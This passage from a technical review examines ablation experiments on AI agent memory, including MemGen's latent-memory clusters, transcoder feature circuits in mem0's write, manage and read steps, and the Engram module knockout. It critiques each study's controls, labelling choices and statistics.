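| Token A, (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1 |
| Centroid 1, (1, 0) | 0.80 | 2 |
| Centroid 2, (0, 1) | 0.60 | 3 |
| Token B, (−3, 4) | 0.00 | 4 |
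| Token C, (0, −1) | −0.60 | 5 |
| Token D, (−1, 0) | −0.80 | 6 |

Centroids 1 and 2 are both on the list, so the experimenters discard this sequence whether they remove cluster 1 or cluster 2. K-means would put the sequence in cluster 1 only, since its average lies 4.24 from the first centroid and 4.47 from the second. If the list had two places, they would discard the sequence only when removing cluster 1. If it had one place, they would not discard it in either case, because token A is nearer than both centroids.

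The vocabulary embeddings thus act as a threshold. A centroid counts as near if fewer than ten other vectors are nearer. The strictness of this threshold depends on how many tokens lie in that direction, not on whether another cluster fits better.

### Which errors increased

Human annotators labeled each of the agent's failed TriviaQA runs with one of eight failure modes, adapted from an earlier survey of reasoning failures. The analysis leaves out failures that fit none of the eight. The last column of the table lists the clusters whose removal made each failure mode more common, according to the paper.

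| Failure mode | What went wrong | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Planning failure | The agent chose unsuitable subgoals, skipped a necessary step or took steps in the wrong order | 2, also 1 |
| Compositional reasoning | It did not manage to combine several facts or steps | 2 |
| Tool parsing error | It wrote a tool call that the software could not read, for instance with an argument missing | 3 |
| Tool response error | The tool returned wrong or incomplete information, or the agent misused what it returned | 3 |
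| Answer formatting failure | The reasoning was largely right but the answer broke the required format | 3 |
| Demand misunderstanding | It solved a different problem or ignored a constraint in the question | 1 |
| Think-act inconsistency | Its action contradicted its own reasoning | 1 |
| False belief | It reasoned from a wrong assumption about the environment, the user or the task | none named |

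Zhang, Fu and Yan interpret cluster 2 as planning memory and cluster 3 as procedural memory, meaning knowledge of how to use tools and lay out answers. They think clusters 1 and 4 contribute to working memory, which keeps earlier context available so that the reasoning stays consistent. They illustrate this with cluster 1 but name no particular failure for cluster 4. Removing cluster 1 also harmed planning, which they take as a sign that the clusters are not fully independent and that the kinds of memory interact.

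The paper's text describes the size of these changes only in general terms: removing cluster 2 "substantially increases" planning and compositional failures, and removing cluster 3 brings a "marked increase" in the three failures listed for it. If removing cluster 2 mainly harms planning while removing cluster 3 mainly harms tool use and formatting, the latent sequences can't all be interchangeable, because a general loss of ability would have raised the same errors both times. Several features of the design make it hard to know whether the pattern is real and whether the clusters cause it.

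### Two removals can delete the same memories

In the toy example, one sequence was deleted by both removals. The real list had ten places and there were only four centroids, so all four could appear on it at once. How often that happened depends on where the latent memories lie relative to the vocabulary. Vectors from one trained module often share a large component, so they point in roughly the same direction. If the latent memories do this, every centroid could be nearer to a new memory than almost any vocabulary token is. In the extreme case, each of the four removals would delete every sequence, and the agent would revert to the unmodified model all four times.

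The different error patterns count against this extreme, unless they are due to chance, but a partial overlap could easily remain. Suppose the agent produces 100 sequences, removing cluster 1 deletes 60, removing cluster 2 deletes 50, and 40 are in both sets. If the agent needs those 40 for planning, either removal will harm planning. An experimenter would then see that cluster 1 "also" affects planning, as Zhang, Fu and Yan report. They attribute this to interaction between two kinds of memory, but overlap between the deleted sets could produce it without any interaction.

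The rule can also wrongly keep a sequence that K-means would have assigned to a cluster. If ten vocabulary tokens lie nearer to the sequence than any centroid does, it remains after all four removals.

The paper does not report how many sequences each removal deleted, or how many any two removals shared. Both counts would be easy to get from the run logs. Assigning each sequence only to its nearest centroid would prevent overlap, because each sequence would then belong to exactly one cluster.

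### No comparison with random deletion

Zhang, Fu and Yan describe no control in which the same number of sequences is deleted at random. Without one, a large cluster can look more important than a small one merely because removing it deletes more sequences. Suppose removing cluster 2 adds 15 planning failures. If deleting the same number of sequences at random adds 12, only 3 of the 15 are specific to cluster 2.

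Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the control matters. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B with the SFT weaver, varied only the policy for inserting memories, and measured accuracy on TriviaQA.

| When the weaver runs | TriviaQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random token positions, probability 0.2 | 63.55 |
| At random token positions, probability 0.5 | 57.28 |
| At random token positions, probability 0.8 | 62.22 |
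| At every punctuation mark | 64.15 |
| When the trained trigger calls it | 65.02 |

Accuracy varied by 7.74 points even though the experimenters had not targeted any particular kind of memory for removal. It fell and then rose again as random insertions became more frequent. The three random settings ranked differently on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the 0.5 setting scored best at 16.66% and the 0.8 setting worst at 12.63%. Some of this variation is probably noise. Even so, removing a cluster changes how many memories the agent receives and when it receives them, and either change could affect its errors regardless of what the deleted memories contained.

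A good control would therefore match the stage of the run as well as the number of deletions. If most sequences near centroid 3 occur just before a search query, the random deletions should also fall just before search queries.

Deleting one memory can change later ones. Without it, the reasoner may write a different sentence, so the trigger may fire at different points and the weaver will start from different hidden states. The next memory may then belong to a cluster that the rule keeps, so cluster 1 could provide some of the help the agent lost with cluster 2. The experiment measures the total effect of applying the rule throughout a run, including any such compensation, which can make a cluster look less important than it normally is.

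### One label for each failed run

An agent can make several mistakes in one run, such as planning badly and formatting its answer wrongly. Because annotators could give each run only one label, an increase in one failure mode can hide another or reduce its count.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, an agent with its memory intact succeeds 70 times, fails at planning 10 times and fails at formatting 20 times. Removing a cluster that affects only planning then spoils the plan in half of the 90 runs that had no planning failure, or 35 of the successes and 10 of the formatting failures. Those 10 formatting failures now contain both errors, so the failure counts depend on which error the annotators record.

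| Outcome | Memory intact | Cluster removed, label the first error | Cluster removed, label the last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| Planning failure | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Answer formatting failure | 20 | 10 | 20 |

If annotators label each run by its first error, the count of formatting failures falls by half after the memory is removed, even though the agent formats its answers exactly as badly as before. The increase in planning failures also depends on the labeling convention, and is 45 under one and 35 under the other. The appendix defines the eight categories but gives no rule for runs that fit more than one.

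One type of error can also cause another. A poor plan can lead to a vague search query, which returns irrelevant documents, and the agent then bases a wrong answer on them. That run could count as a planning failure or as a tool response error, which covers both bad information from the tool and the agent's misuse of good information. The choice matters because the first label supports the planning interpretation and the second supports the procedural one. Annotators could instead mark each of the eight error types as present or absent in every run, so that a run with two errors adds to both counts.

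Zhang, Fu and Yan do not state how many runs they labelled, how many annotators they used, how often the annotators agreed, or whether the annotators knew which cluster was missing. The number of runs is especially important because there are 32 comparisons (four clusters times eight failure modes). If an agent failed about 24 times in 100 runs, which is close to MemGen's rate with Qwen3-8B, and the failures were spread evenly, each mode would occur about three times. Even if removing a cluster only changed at random which runs failed and how, the largest of the 32 increases would typically be four or five runs. One failure mode would then appear to more than double, and the removed cluster would look like the memory for the corresponding ability. With a thousand runs per condition, chance would be a much less plausible explanation for a doubling.

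The clusters were also not named until the results were known. A stricter test would be to name the clusters first, predict which failures removing each one should increase, and then check the predictions on new questions or with another base model.

### What the memories might contain

Zhang, Fu and Yan also converted the latent tokens into ordinary tokens, which they call forced decoding. The resulting text is unreadable but has repeated patterns. They give examples from four TriviaQA questions, about an Andrew Lloyd Webber musical, the song "Kiss You All Over", Michael Jackson's autobiography and the highest mountain in Africa. In three of the four, the memory before the agent's first thought decodes to almost the same string, roughly "UPPORT...eniable certif". The fourth differs only in its first half. In the run about the song, the same string appears again just before the final answer.

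Forced decoding is crude, since vectors that differ in important ways can decode to the same token. But if the vectors are as similar as their decoded strings, they can't contain much about the particular question. They might work more like a fixed prompt that nudges the reasoner to write a well-formed search query or to finish with an answer in the right format. That would fit a procedural role better than a role as working memory for what the agent has just read.

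Two of the paper's other results are compatible with this. A weaver trained only on KodCode, a programming benchmark, raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 36.6% to 54.2%, so at least some of what it learned was general. With SmolLM3-3B, the SFT version of MemGen raised TriviaQA accuracy from 10.47% to 68.13%. The unmodified model may have failed many questions simply because it handled the search-and-answer format badly, although we can't tell from the scores alone. Swapping the latent memories between two questions would show whether their content matters.

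The clusters may also reflect when a memory occurs. The paper prints further examples by cluster from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one cluster, all five printed memories come before the first word of the solution and are mostly the token "even" repeated. In the others, the printed memories follow a comma or full stop partway through the solution and decode to strings like "-animate." or "-login.". K-means seems to have separated opening memories from later ones, at least for these problems.

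If the TriviaQA clusters also correspond to stages of the run, removing one would remove memory at one stage. Removing the memories before the first thought would presumably harm planning, and removing those before the answer would presumably harm formatting, even if every memory had the same general effect on the reasoner. The link between cluster and stage is less clear in the TriviaQA examples, since one string can occur both at the start and at the end of a run. A control that removed random memories from the same stage would show whether the harm depends on which memories are removed or only on the stage.

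These strings are also hard to match to the functions. The appendix gives the number of clusters as four, but the text mentions clusters 0 to 4. For TriviaQA alone, it describes a cluster 0 whose strings often end in "SOC", then assigns functions to clusters 1 to 4. Perhaps the numbering starts at 0 in one analysis and at 1 in the other, or perhaps one of them used five clusters. Either way, a reader cannot tell which function belongs to the "SOC" memories. The four printed TriviaQA examples don't help, because their strings end in "certif" instead. They may come from a different base model.

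### Publication, code and later use

The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract in the proceedings still makes the strong claim that MemGen "spontaneously evolves distinct human-like memory faculties", without mentioning that the evidence comes from removing clusters on one benchmark.

The code's instructions, in a copy that the user LCZZZZ uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explain how to train and evaluate the weaver and the trigger, but not how to cluster the memories, filter them during a run or label the failures. Anyone repeating the experiment from these instructions would have to rebuild those steps from the appendix and would need new human labels.

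No independent replication of the cluster removal appears to have been published. Later work uses MemGen mainly as a baseline. *TIMA* (2026), a system that keeps refining its latent memory during use, outperforms MemGen by 1.8% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment. *ActiveMem* (2026), which organises latent memory as a tree, also compares itself with MemGen. Its MemGen scores on SmolLM3-3B match the original ones to the second decimal on all eight benchmarks, which suggests that they were copied rather than measured again. *LatentMem* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), led by Muxin Fu, one of MemGen's creators, applies latent memory to teams of agents. It generates eight latent tokens for each agent from the agent's role and a relevant past run, and reports gains of up to 19.36% over teams without such memory. These results show that latent memory can be useful, but not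 whether it divides into planning, procedural and working memory.

Surveys classify MemGen's memory differently. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) discusses MemGen under procedural memory, as a way to accumulate reasoning traces over time, while Hu and colleagues classify it as both working and experiential memory. These labels may be based on how the system operates rather than on the removal experiment. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) describes how MemGen generates memory without mentioning the three faculties, and calls latent memory in general "largely opaque and difficult to interpret".

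## Ablating features in an agent's write, manage and read steps

MemGen's memories are vectors, so discarding one removes part of the memory itself. Other agents store memory as text and use a language model to decide what to save, what to change and how to answer from it. Researchers can leave the text alone and intervene on the model's internal activity during these steps. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, using four Qwen-3 models with 0.6B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. For each step, they looked for a few internal features that the model relies on and set them to zero. They then measured the effect on the model's next token and, in a separate test, on what the agent stored and answered.

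### Three calls to one model

Their main test system was mem0, an open-source program that stores facts about a user as short sentences. It calls the language model for three jobs:

1. **Write** extracts facts from a conversation. From "I'm planning a trip to Hawaii" it should save "User is planning a trip to Hawaii".
2. **Manage** compares each new fact with similar stored ones and answers ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.
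3. **Read** answers a question from five stored facts. A search program picks these facts by comparing embeddings, without calling the language model.

Only the written store carries information from one call to the next, so an early mistake can surface much later. In one example, the 0.6B model received a fact unrelated to a stored memory, answered UPDATE and overwrote the memory, while the 8B model answered NONE.

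To trace what happens inside each call, Mao and colleagues wrote prompts of 45 to 65 tokens that end with the opening of the model's reply. The next token is the decision in Manage and the start of the answer in Read. In Write, the opening includes the word "User", so the next token is usually a verb, such as "is" in the Hawaii example.

### Transcoders

The neurons of an MLP layer are hard to study individually because each tends to take part in many unrelated computations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the same input while keeping most of its own units at zero. In the version that Mao and colleagues use,

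z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ′ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the input to the MLP, z lists the activity of every feature, and ĥ′ approximates the MLP's output. The function f sets negative values to zero. Each feature that remains active adds its own column of W_dec to the output, in proportion to its activity.

The transcoders came from Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who used them in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Each has 163,840 features per layer, while a hidden state of the 8B model has 4,096 coordinates. Hanna and Ameisen note that few such studies exist for large models because open transcoders for them are lacking. That lack also limits how far this kind of memory study can extend.

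To change a feature, the experimenters replace z with an altered version z′ and add W_dec(z′ − z) to the real MLP output. This preserves the part of the output that the transcoder fails to capture. Suppose a feature has activity 3 and its column in W_dec is (0.2, −0.1). Setting the activity to zero subtracts (0.6, −0.3) from the output, while multiplying it by five adds (2.4, −1.2).

### Finding the features for each step

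Mao and colleagues traced which features led to the next token, using 200 prompts for each step and model size. They kept only cases that a larger model, Qwen-3 32B, had judged correct, so the features come from successful memory operations.

Tracing is difficult in the original model because one feature can affect another both by adding to its input directly and by changing the attention weights, which alters which earlier tokens contribute. Mao and colleagues fix the attention weights and the factors that rescale the hidden states at their values from the original run. The remaining connections between active features are then linear, so each contribution can be calculated by multiplication. If feature A has activity 3 and each unit of A adds 0.2 to the input of feature B, A contributes 0.6 to B. One backward pass from the predicted token gives the contributions of all earlier features.

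The result for each prompt is a feature circuit, a network of features with weighted links from the input tokens to the output. Mao and colleagues kept the 4,096 most influential features in each circuit, pruned the weaker ones, and counted how often each feature ranked among the top 20 across prompts. In the 8B model, the typical feature appeared in one prompt, while the ten most frequent each appeared in at least 76.

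In the 8B Write circuit, a feature in layer 22 responds to first-person subjects such as "I", features in layer 28 respond to particular words such as "planning", and a group around layer 34 combines many kinds of content. The Manage circuit starts earlier, with features in layers 13 to 18 that respond to the content of the old and new facts regardless of the decision. Layers 19 to 28 contain different features for different decisions. On new prompts, a feature associated with UPDATE was active in 92% of the cases where the model chose UPDATE, and the model chose UPDATE in 73% of the cases where the feature was active.

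### The causal gap

A feature that scores highly in tracing may still matter little when someone removes it, so Mao and colleagues reserved 30% of the prompts, 60 for each step and size, for an ablation test. They set the ten most frequent features to zero and measured Δp, the change in the probability of the token the model originally preferred. As a control, they did the same with ten random features that were active in the same layers and at the same token position, and averaged the results over five random sets. The causal gap is the distance between the two average changes:

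causal gap = |Δp_circuit − Δp_random|

For Manage at 0.6B, removing the circuit features lowered the probability by .209, while removing random features as a control raised it by .050. The rise in the control accounts for about a fifth of the .259 gap between the two.

The table gives the gaps with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | .004 (−.003 to .011) | .259 (.198 to .321) | .012 (−.005 to .029) |
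| 4B | .697 (.601 to .789) | .417 (.341 to .492) | .374 (.264 to .484) |
| 8B | .224 (.131 to .318) | .172 (.108 to .237) | .142 (.085 to .200) |
| 14B | .351 (.271 to .432) | .048 (.021 to .075) | .146 (.094 to .198) |

The control rules out the possibility that removing any ten active features from these layers would do equal harm. However, like the random masking that Liu and colleagues used, it doesn't match the strength of the selected units. Features that rank in the top 20 on many prompts probably have larger outputs than random active ones. Random features with similar activity and column lengths would make a stricter comparison.

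At 0.6B only Manage shows a gap, and at 4B all three steps do. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can route memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them. The table supports a narrower claim, because the 0.6B agent saved the right fact for 54% of benchmark questions. It therefore has some ability to write memories, even though removing ten features had no visible effect on its Write step. Mao and colleagues note that a gap may also be near zero because the computation is spread over many features or because the transcoders miss it. The gaps also don't track ability among the larger models. From 4B to 14B, the share of questions with the right fact in memory rose from 83.8% to 92.2%, while the Write gap fell by half.

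The reply format could also produce the early Manage gap. In the Manage step, the model always chooses among the same four words, so a feature that only promotes "UPDATE" will recur in many prompts and reach the top ten. Answers in the Read step vary by question, so features that promote a particular answer rarely recur. Running the same test on a four-way choice unrelated to memory would show whether the 0.6B result comes from managing memory or from choosing among a few fixed answers.

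### A late group of features shared by Write and Read

Write and Read rely on some of the same features, which Mao and colleagues call a hub. In the 8B model, the hub consists of about ten features around layer 34, the second-to-last layer. Among the 30 most frequent features for each step, Write shared seven with Read and four with Manage at 0.6B; eight with Read and four with Manage at 4B; and five with Read and none with Manage at 14B.

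Transplanting the activity of the hub's ten main features from one prompt into an unrelated one tests what the hub carries. In the 8B model, transplants between Read prompts changed the preferred token in 110 of 200 cases. Transplants from Read into Write changed it in 185, and those from Write into Read in 20. The recipient never switched to the donor's answer. Transplants between Read prompts changed the preferred token in no cases at 4B and in ten at 14B.

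Mao and colleagues take this to mean that the hub carries a transferable state rather than specific content. But if the donor's content never shows up in the recipient's answer, the transplant may simply have disturbed the computation. The control for this experiment is also weak. It used features from the same layers with shifted index numbers, and since only a small share of the 163,840 features is active at any time, most of the control features were probably zero in both prompts. Replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing, which would explain why the control had no effect.

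Another experiment steered the hub along a direction meant to represent reliance on memory. Mao and colleagues used 200 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, in three versions. The memory gave the right answer, gave a wrong answer, or was absent. With z as the hub's activity, the direction was

d = ½(z_right + z_wrong) − z_absent

They then added βd to the hub while the model read a wrong memory, and measured

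M = log P(answer in memory) − log P(answer the model already knew)

If d controls reliance on memory, positive β should raise M and negative β should lower it. The table shows the changes in M.

| Model | β = −2 | β = −1 | β = +1 | β = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | −1.53 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −1.39 |
| 8B | −0.85 | −0.53 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| 14B | −0.84 | −0.43 | +0.30 | +0.40 |

Only the 14B model behaves as predicted at every strength. A change of +0.30 multiplies the odds in favour of the memory's answer by 1.35. At 4B, pushing in either direction lowers M by nearly the same amount, which looks like general disruption. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark on conflicts between a tool's output and a model's own knowledge, reports a similar problem with feature steering. Strong steering made the model follow the tool's wrong answer less often, but the model then gave neither the tool's answer nor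 its own.

Mao and colleagues also argue that the model uses the hub to draw on any text in the prompt, and that memory prompts activate it along a distinct direction. To test this, they presented the same facts either as retrieved memories or as an ordinary passage, and computed a direction for each framing. The cosine similarity was 0.74 between the two directions and 0.94 between directions from two halves of the memory data, so the framing seems to alter the hub's activity.

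The steering results are harder to interpret. With β = +1, adding the memory direction changed M by −2.30 on memory prompts, so the model relied less on memory. The earlier experiment found a change of +0.10 in the 8B model at the same strength. Mao and colleagues attribute the −2.30 to dampening, so they may have reversed the sign of β, but even a reversed sign gave only −0.53 in the earlier experiment. On the ordinary passages, the memory direction changed M by +1.02. They call this the wrong sign, although the definition predicts an increase. Until someone resolves the conflict, these numbers can't show that the model has a direction specific to memory.

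### The same steps in a different memory system

Features found with mem0's prompts could be specific to their wording, so Mao and colleagues repeated the tracing with A-MEM, which stores each memory as a note with keywords and tags and links related notes. The gaps emerged in the same order, at 0.6B for Manage and only from 4B for Write and Read. This makes it less likely that mem0's exact prompts produced the result. The concern about reply formats remains, because A-MEM's Manage step also opens with a choice from a fixed list, in this case whether existing notes should change.

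At 8B, the two systems shared 13 of their top 30 Read features, five Write features and three Manage features. The hub's most frequent feature appeared in both systems' Write circuits. It also ranked first in A-MEM's Manage step, which rewrites the descriptions of old notes and so has to handle their content.

The overlap in Read features is less informative than it seems. The systems already shared 14 Read features at 0.6B, where removing mem0's or A-MEM's Read features had no detectable effect. Both Read prompts contain memories, a question and the same opening for the reply, so similar features could appear in both without having much effect on the answer.

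### From one token to a complete run

Mao and colleagues also ran the complete mem0 agent on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long conversation histories. They multiplied the activity of Write and Read features by a fixed factor throughout each run; a factor of zero ablates them. They measured fact recall (how often the right fact enters the store) and answer accuracy. Each cell gives fact recall, then accuracy.

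| Factor | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | .540 / .340 | .838 / .562 | .900 / .574 | .922 / .586 |
| 0× | .536 / .336 | .794 / .534 | .240 / .428 | .968 / .598 |
| 2× | .532 / .334 | .838 / .550 | .922 / .582 | .922 / .582 |
| 3× | .518 / .312 | .744 / .554 | .928 / .584 | .918 / .582 |
| 5× | .218 / .262 | .218 / .332 | .932 / .598 | .794 / .534 |
| 10× | .546 / .312 | .866 / .582 | .918 / .562 | .964 / .558 |

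Ablating the selected features in the 8B model cut fact recall from .900 to .240, the clearest sign in the study that an agent's memory depends on them. Ablating random features or multiplying them by five changed the results by less than one percentage point at every model size. Setting a feature to zero and doubling it change the MLP's output by equal amounts in opposite directions. Doubling the selected features slightly improved recall, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the loss from ablation.

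Accuracy fell much less than recall. After ablation, the 8B agent answered 214 questions correctly but had the right fact in its store for only 120, so at least 94 correct answers came without that fact. Perhaps the agent guessed, or stored the information in a form that didn't count toward recall.

The single-token results rank the models differently from the fact-recall results. The Write gap was .697 at 4B and only .224 at 8B, but ablation lowered fact recall by 4 points at 4B and by 66 at 8B. At 14B, where the Write gap was .351, ablation raised recall by almost 5 points. Mao and colleagues suggest that the 14B model spreads the work over so many features that the selected ones are redundant, but ablating redundant features should leave recall unchanged, not improve it.

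The two tests ablate different features. The gap comes from removing the ten most frequent features of one step. The full run removes enough Write and Read features to cover 80% of the traced influence, and that number varies with the model. The reversal between 4B and 8B may therefore reflect the choice of features. Zeroing the same ten Write features in the full run would settle this.

Even with identical features, a token's probability can poorly predict what an agent does. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of "is" after "User" from 0.9 to 0.2, and the model writes "User plans to visit Hawaii" instead of "User is planning a trip to Hawaii". This 0.7 drop is about as large as the one in the 4B Write test, but the agent still stores the fact.

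Small drops in per-token accuracy can also add up over a whole memory entry. If a model gets each token of a 20-token entry right with probability 0.99, it writes the whole entry correctly 82% of the time. An ablation that lowers each probability to 0.95 would be hard to notice in a test of one token, but it would reduce that figure to 36%. A causal gap shows that certain features affect a particular token in a particular prompt. Researchers have to run the agent to completion to learn whether it remembers less.

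### An odd response to stronger amplification

At 4B, multiplying the features by five reduced fact recall from .838 to .218, while multiplying them by ten gave .866, slightly better than no intervention. The drop at 5× is hard to explain as damage from too strong an intervention, because for a given feature activity, the 10× setting adds more than twice as much to the MLP's output, in the same direction.

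Mao and colleagues attribute the result to a narrow operating range at 4B, but the table shows similar dips at other model sizes. At 0.6B, recall fell to .218 at 5× and returned to .546 at 10×, and at 14B it fell to .794 and returned to .964. Only the 8B model did well at 5×. The 0.6B and 4B models also have the same score at 5×, 109 questions out of 500. That could be a coincidence, a floor made up of questions that count as recalled whatever the agent stores, or a mistake in running or recording the experiment. Repeating the 5× runs and adding runs at 4×, 6× and 7× would help distinguish these possibilities. For now, the 5× results outside 8B are weak evidence about how the models work.

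### Predicting which step failed

Mao and colleagues then tried to use the features to diagnose wrong answers. At 8B, they sorted 193 failed questions by cause. In 76, the right fact never entered the store (a Write failure). In 38, a bad decision later damaged or overwrote it (Manage), and in 79, the fact was in the store but the answer was still wrong (Read).

The diagnostic uses a bank of 30 features for each step, chosen to distinguish that step from the other two. For a failed case, it zeroes one bank at a time and attributes the failure to the step whose bank, when zeroed, most reduces the probability of the model's preferred token. The table compares these attributions with the labels.

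| Labelled cause | Blamed Write | Blamed Manage | Blamed Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 59 | 8 | 9 |
| Manage | 3 | 29 | 6 |
| Read | 5 | 15 | 59 |

The diagnostic is right in 147 cases (76.2%). The best of the four alternatives Mao and colleagues tried, a classifier trained on labelled failures, is right in about 122 (63.4%).

The diagnostic's accuracy has a standard error of √(0.762 × 0.238 / 193), or about 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 82%. Its lead of about 25 cases over the classifier is unlikely to be due to chance. Because both methods labelled the same failures, the uncertainty in that lead depends on how often exactly one of them was right. The lead is least certain if the two were never wrong on the same case. Then only the diagnostic would have been right in 71 cases and only the classifier in 46, and a fair coin would give a split at least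 that uneven about 3% of the time.

Mao and colleagues report a score of 51.0% for always naming the most common cause, but the correct figure is 40.9%, since the largest group, Read, has 79 of the 193 cases. The published figure equals 79 out of 155, the total without the 38 Manage failures. The correction increases the diagnostic's advantage over this baseline. It also means that a set of rules based on the answer text, which scored 45.4%, does better than the baseline, not worse.

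Accuracy was lower in other settings, at 57.1% with the 4B model, 70.4% with the 14B model, and 68.3% and 72.5% on two further benchmarks with the 8B model. It also varied with the number of stored facts the search supplied for Manage, from 76.2% with five to about 66% with one or ten. A language model identified the Manage failures and agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, so the labels also contain errors.

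### Whether a sensitive step is the faulty one

The accuracy figures show that the diagnostic can predict the labels, but not that the step it identifies caused the failure, because a step that works properly can be highly sensitive to ablation. Suppose the Write step fails to save the user's trip to Hawaii, and the store contains only an old note about Rome. Asked where the user is going, the Read step correctly returns what is in the store, "Rome". Zeroing the Read features may reduce the probability of "Rome" more than any other ablation, in which case the diagnostic would attribute the failure to Read.

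The diagnostic can also miss the cause of a failure, because it measures what the faulty output depends on, and the cause may be something missing. If Write failed because the features that should have picked out "Hawaii" never became active, setting them to zero changes nothing.

Repairing the step is a more direct test. In *MEMTRACE*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) define the decisive error in a memory system as the earliest faulty operation whose correction would rescue the answer, assuming that everything after it works properly. They give this definition to human annotators and don't replay each run, since later steps might fail for other reasons. Given the text records and the correct answer, their tracing method with GPT-5.4 identified the exact faulty operation in 59% of mem0 failures. This isn't directly comparable with the 76.2% for choosing among three steps, because picking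 one operation out of a long record is harder.

With written memory, researchers can often carry out the repair by adding the missing fact, such as "User is planning a trip to Hawaii", to the store by hand and letting the agent continue. If the agent now answers correctly, the missing fact was decisive. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check on agents that consult records of past tasks. After a failure, the system rewrites part of the record, reruns the task, and keeps the edit only if the agent succeeds or improves enough. Rerunning the task with the old record would show how many of these improvements happen by chance.

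Mao and colleagues also tested a repair for each step. When the diagnostic identified Write as the faulty step, they strengthened the Write features and extracted the facts again. When it identified Manage, they cancelled the latest decision, and when it identified Read, they strengthened the hub. Together these repairs raised fact recall at 8B from .900 to .952, compared with .932 for the best amplification applied to every case. At 4B the targeted repairs had no advantage, reaching .860 compared with .866 for uniform amplification. To show that the diagnosis itself matters, the study would also need to find that each repair does worse on cases where the diagnostic identified a different step.

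The reported gain of five percentage points in fact recall from Read repairs is puzzling, because recall measures whether a fact entered the store, and Read runs after the store is complete.

Some failures also occur outside the language model. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* tested three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them on LoCoMo, one of Mao and colleagues' two additional benchmarks. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods but varied by only three to eight points across writing methods, and most failures appeared at the search stage. Under Mao and colleagues' labels, a failed search would count as a Read failure because the fact is in the store and the answer is wrong, even though no feature in the Read step caused the error.

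### Attention heads and longer trajectories

The transcoders cover only the MLP layers, but attention carries a stored fact from its place in the prompt to the position where the answer begins. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute their own queries, keys and values and can attend to different tokens. Hong and colleagues scored heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant part of a past record just before an important decision. They then masked the top-scoring heads while agents performed full tasks.

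Adding past records to an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B raised its score from 45.52 to 70.90 on ALFWorld and from 29.38 to 67.69 on ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks in a text environment. Masking the top ten heads removed most of both gains, while masking random heads had little effect. This result links particular components to an agent's performance over a whole run, which the causal gap can't do. The heads may also retrieve instructions or recent observations, so masking them in an agent without past records would show how much of the drop in score is specific to memory.

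Masking random heads can also lower a model's score. *HeadMem* (2026) masked the 64 heads of a Llama model that were most involved in looking up details in long documents, and the model's score fell from 82.5 to 7.1. When it masked random sets of 64 heads instead, the median score across ten sets was 48.2, so nearly half of the loss would be expected from removing any 64 heads. All ten random sets scored higher than the selected heads. Reporting the spread this way is more informative than reporting the average of five sets, as Mao and colleagues do.

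Circuit methods have had less success on long and varied trajectories. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that chose actions from a list while browsing live websites. About a third of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. The best combination of strengthened attention heads and weakened MLP layers corrected 8.9% of these errors but spoiled 2.4% of valid actions.

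This was difficult partly because the agent didn't always get its information from the same place. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the action list with noise, the agent's decision changed only if the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and recovered it from its action history. Mao and colleagues select features that recur across hundreds of short, similar prompts. In an agent that switches sources from step to step, that rule could discard features that are essential at some steps but unused at the rest.

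## Switching off a whole memory module: lost information or a disturbed model?

Mao and colleagues had to choose which features to ablate, and their results changed with the choice. Some models keep memory in a separate module, and researchers can avoid this choice by switching off the whole module. But if performance then collapses, the module may have held information the task needs, or the rest of the model may be malfunctioning without an input it had throughout training.

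The best-documented knockouts of this kind were done on language models that answer questions directly, not on agents. The memories in these models hold facts acquired through training or later editing, rather than events from a run.

### Engram

Engram is a large table of vectors indexed by short sequences of tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at Peking University and DeepSeek, introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. At each position in the text, the module does the following:

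1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, such as "Princess of Wales".
2. A fixed formula converts each sequence into row numbers, and the module fetches the vectors in those rows.
3. It compares the fetched vectors with the current hidden state and computes a gate, a number between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the memory's contribution by the gate and adds the result to the hidden state, after a small further transformation.

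The 27-billion-parameter version has 30 layers, with Engram at layers 2 and 15. The table takes up 5.7 billion of the parameters.

Cheng and colleagues knocked out the Engram module by suppressing its output while the model answered questions, leaving everything else unchanged. The model kept 29–44% of its original score on factual benchmarks, with the lowest share on TriviaQA, and 81–93% on reading comprehension, with the highest on the Chinese benchmark C3. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge, while answering questions about a supplied passage depends mostly on attention.

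These percentages slightly exaggerate the contrast because C3 is multiple choice. Guessing among four options would score 25, which is 39% of the 27B model's normal score of 63.6, whereas guessing on TriviaQA would score almost nothing. The model kept about 88% of the part of its C3 score above 25, so most of the contrast remains.

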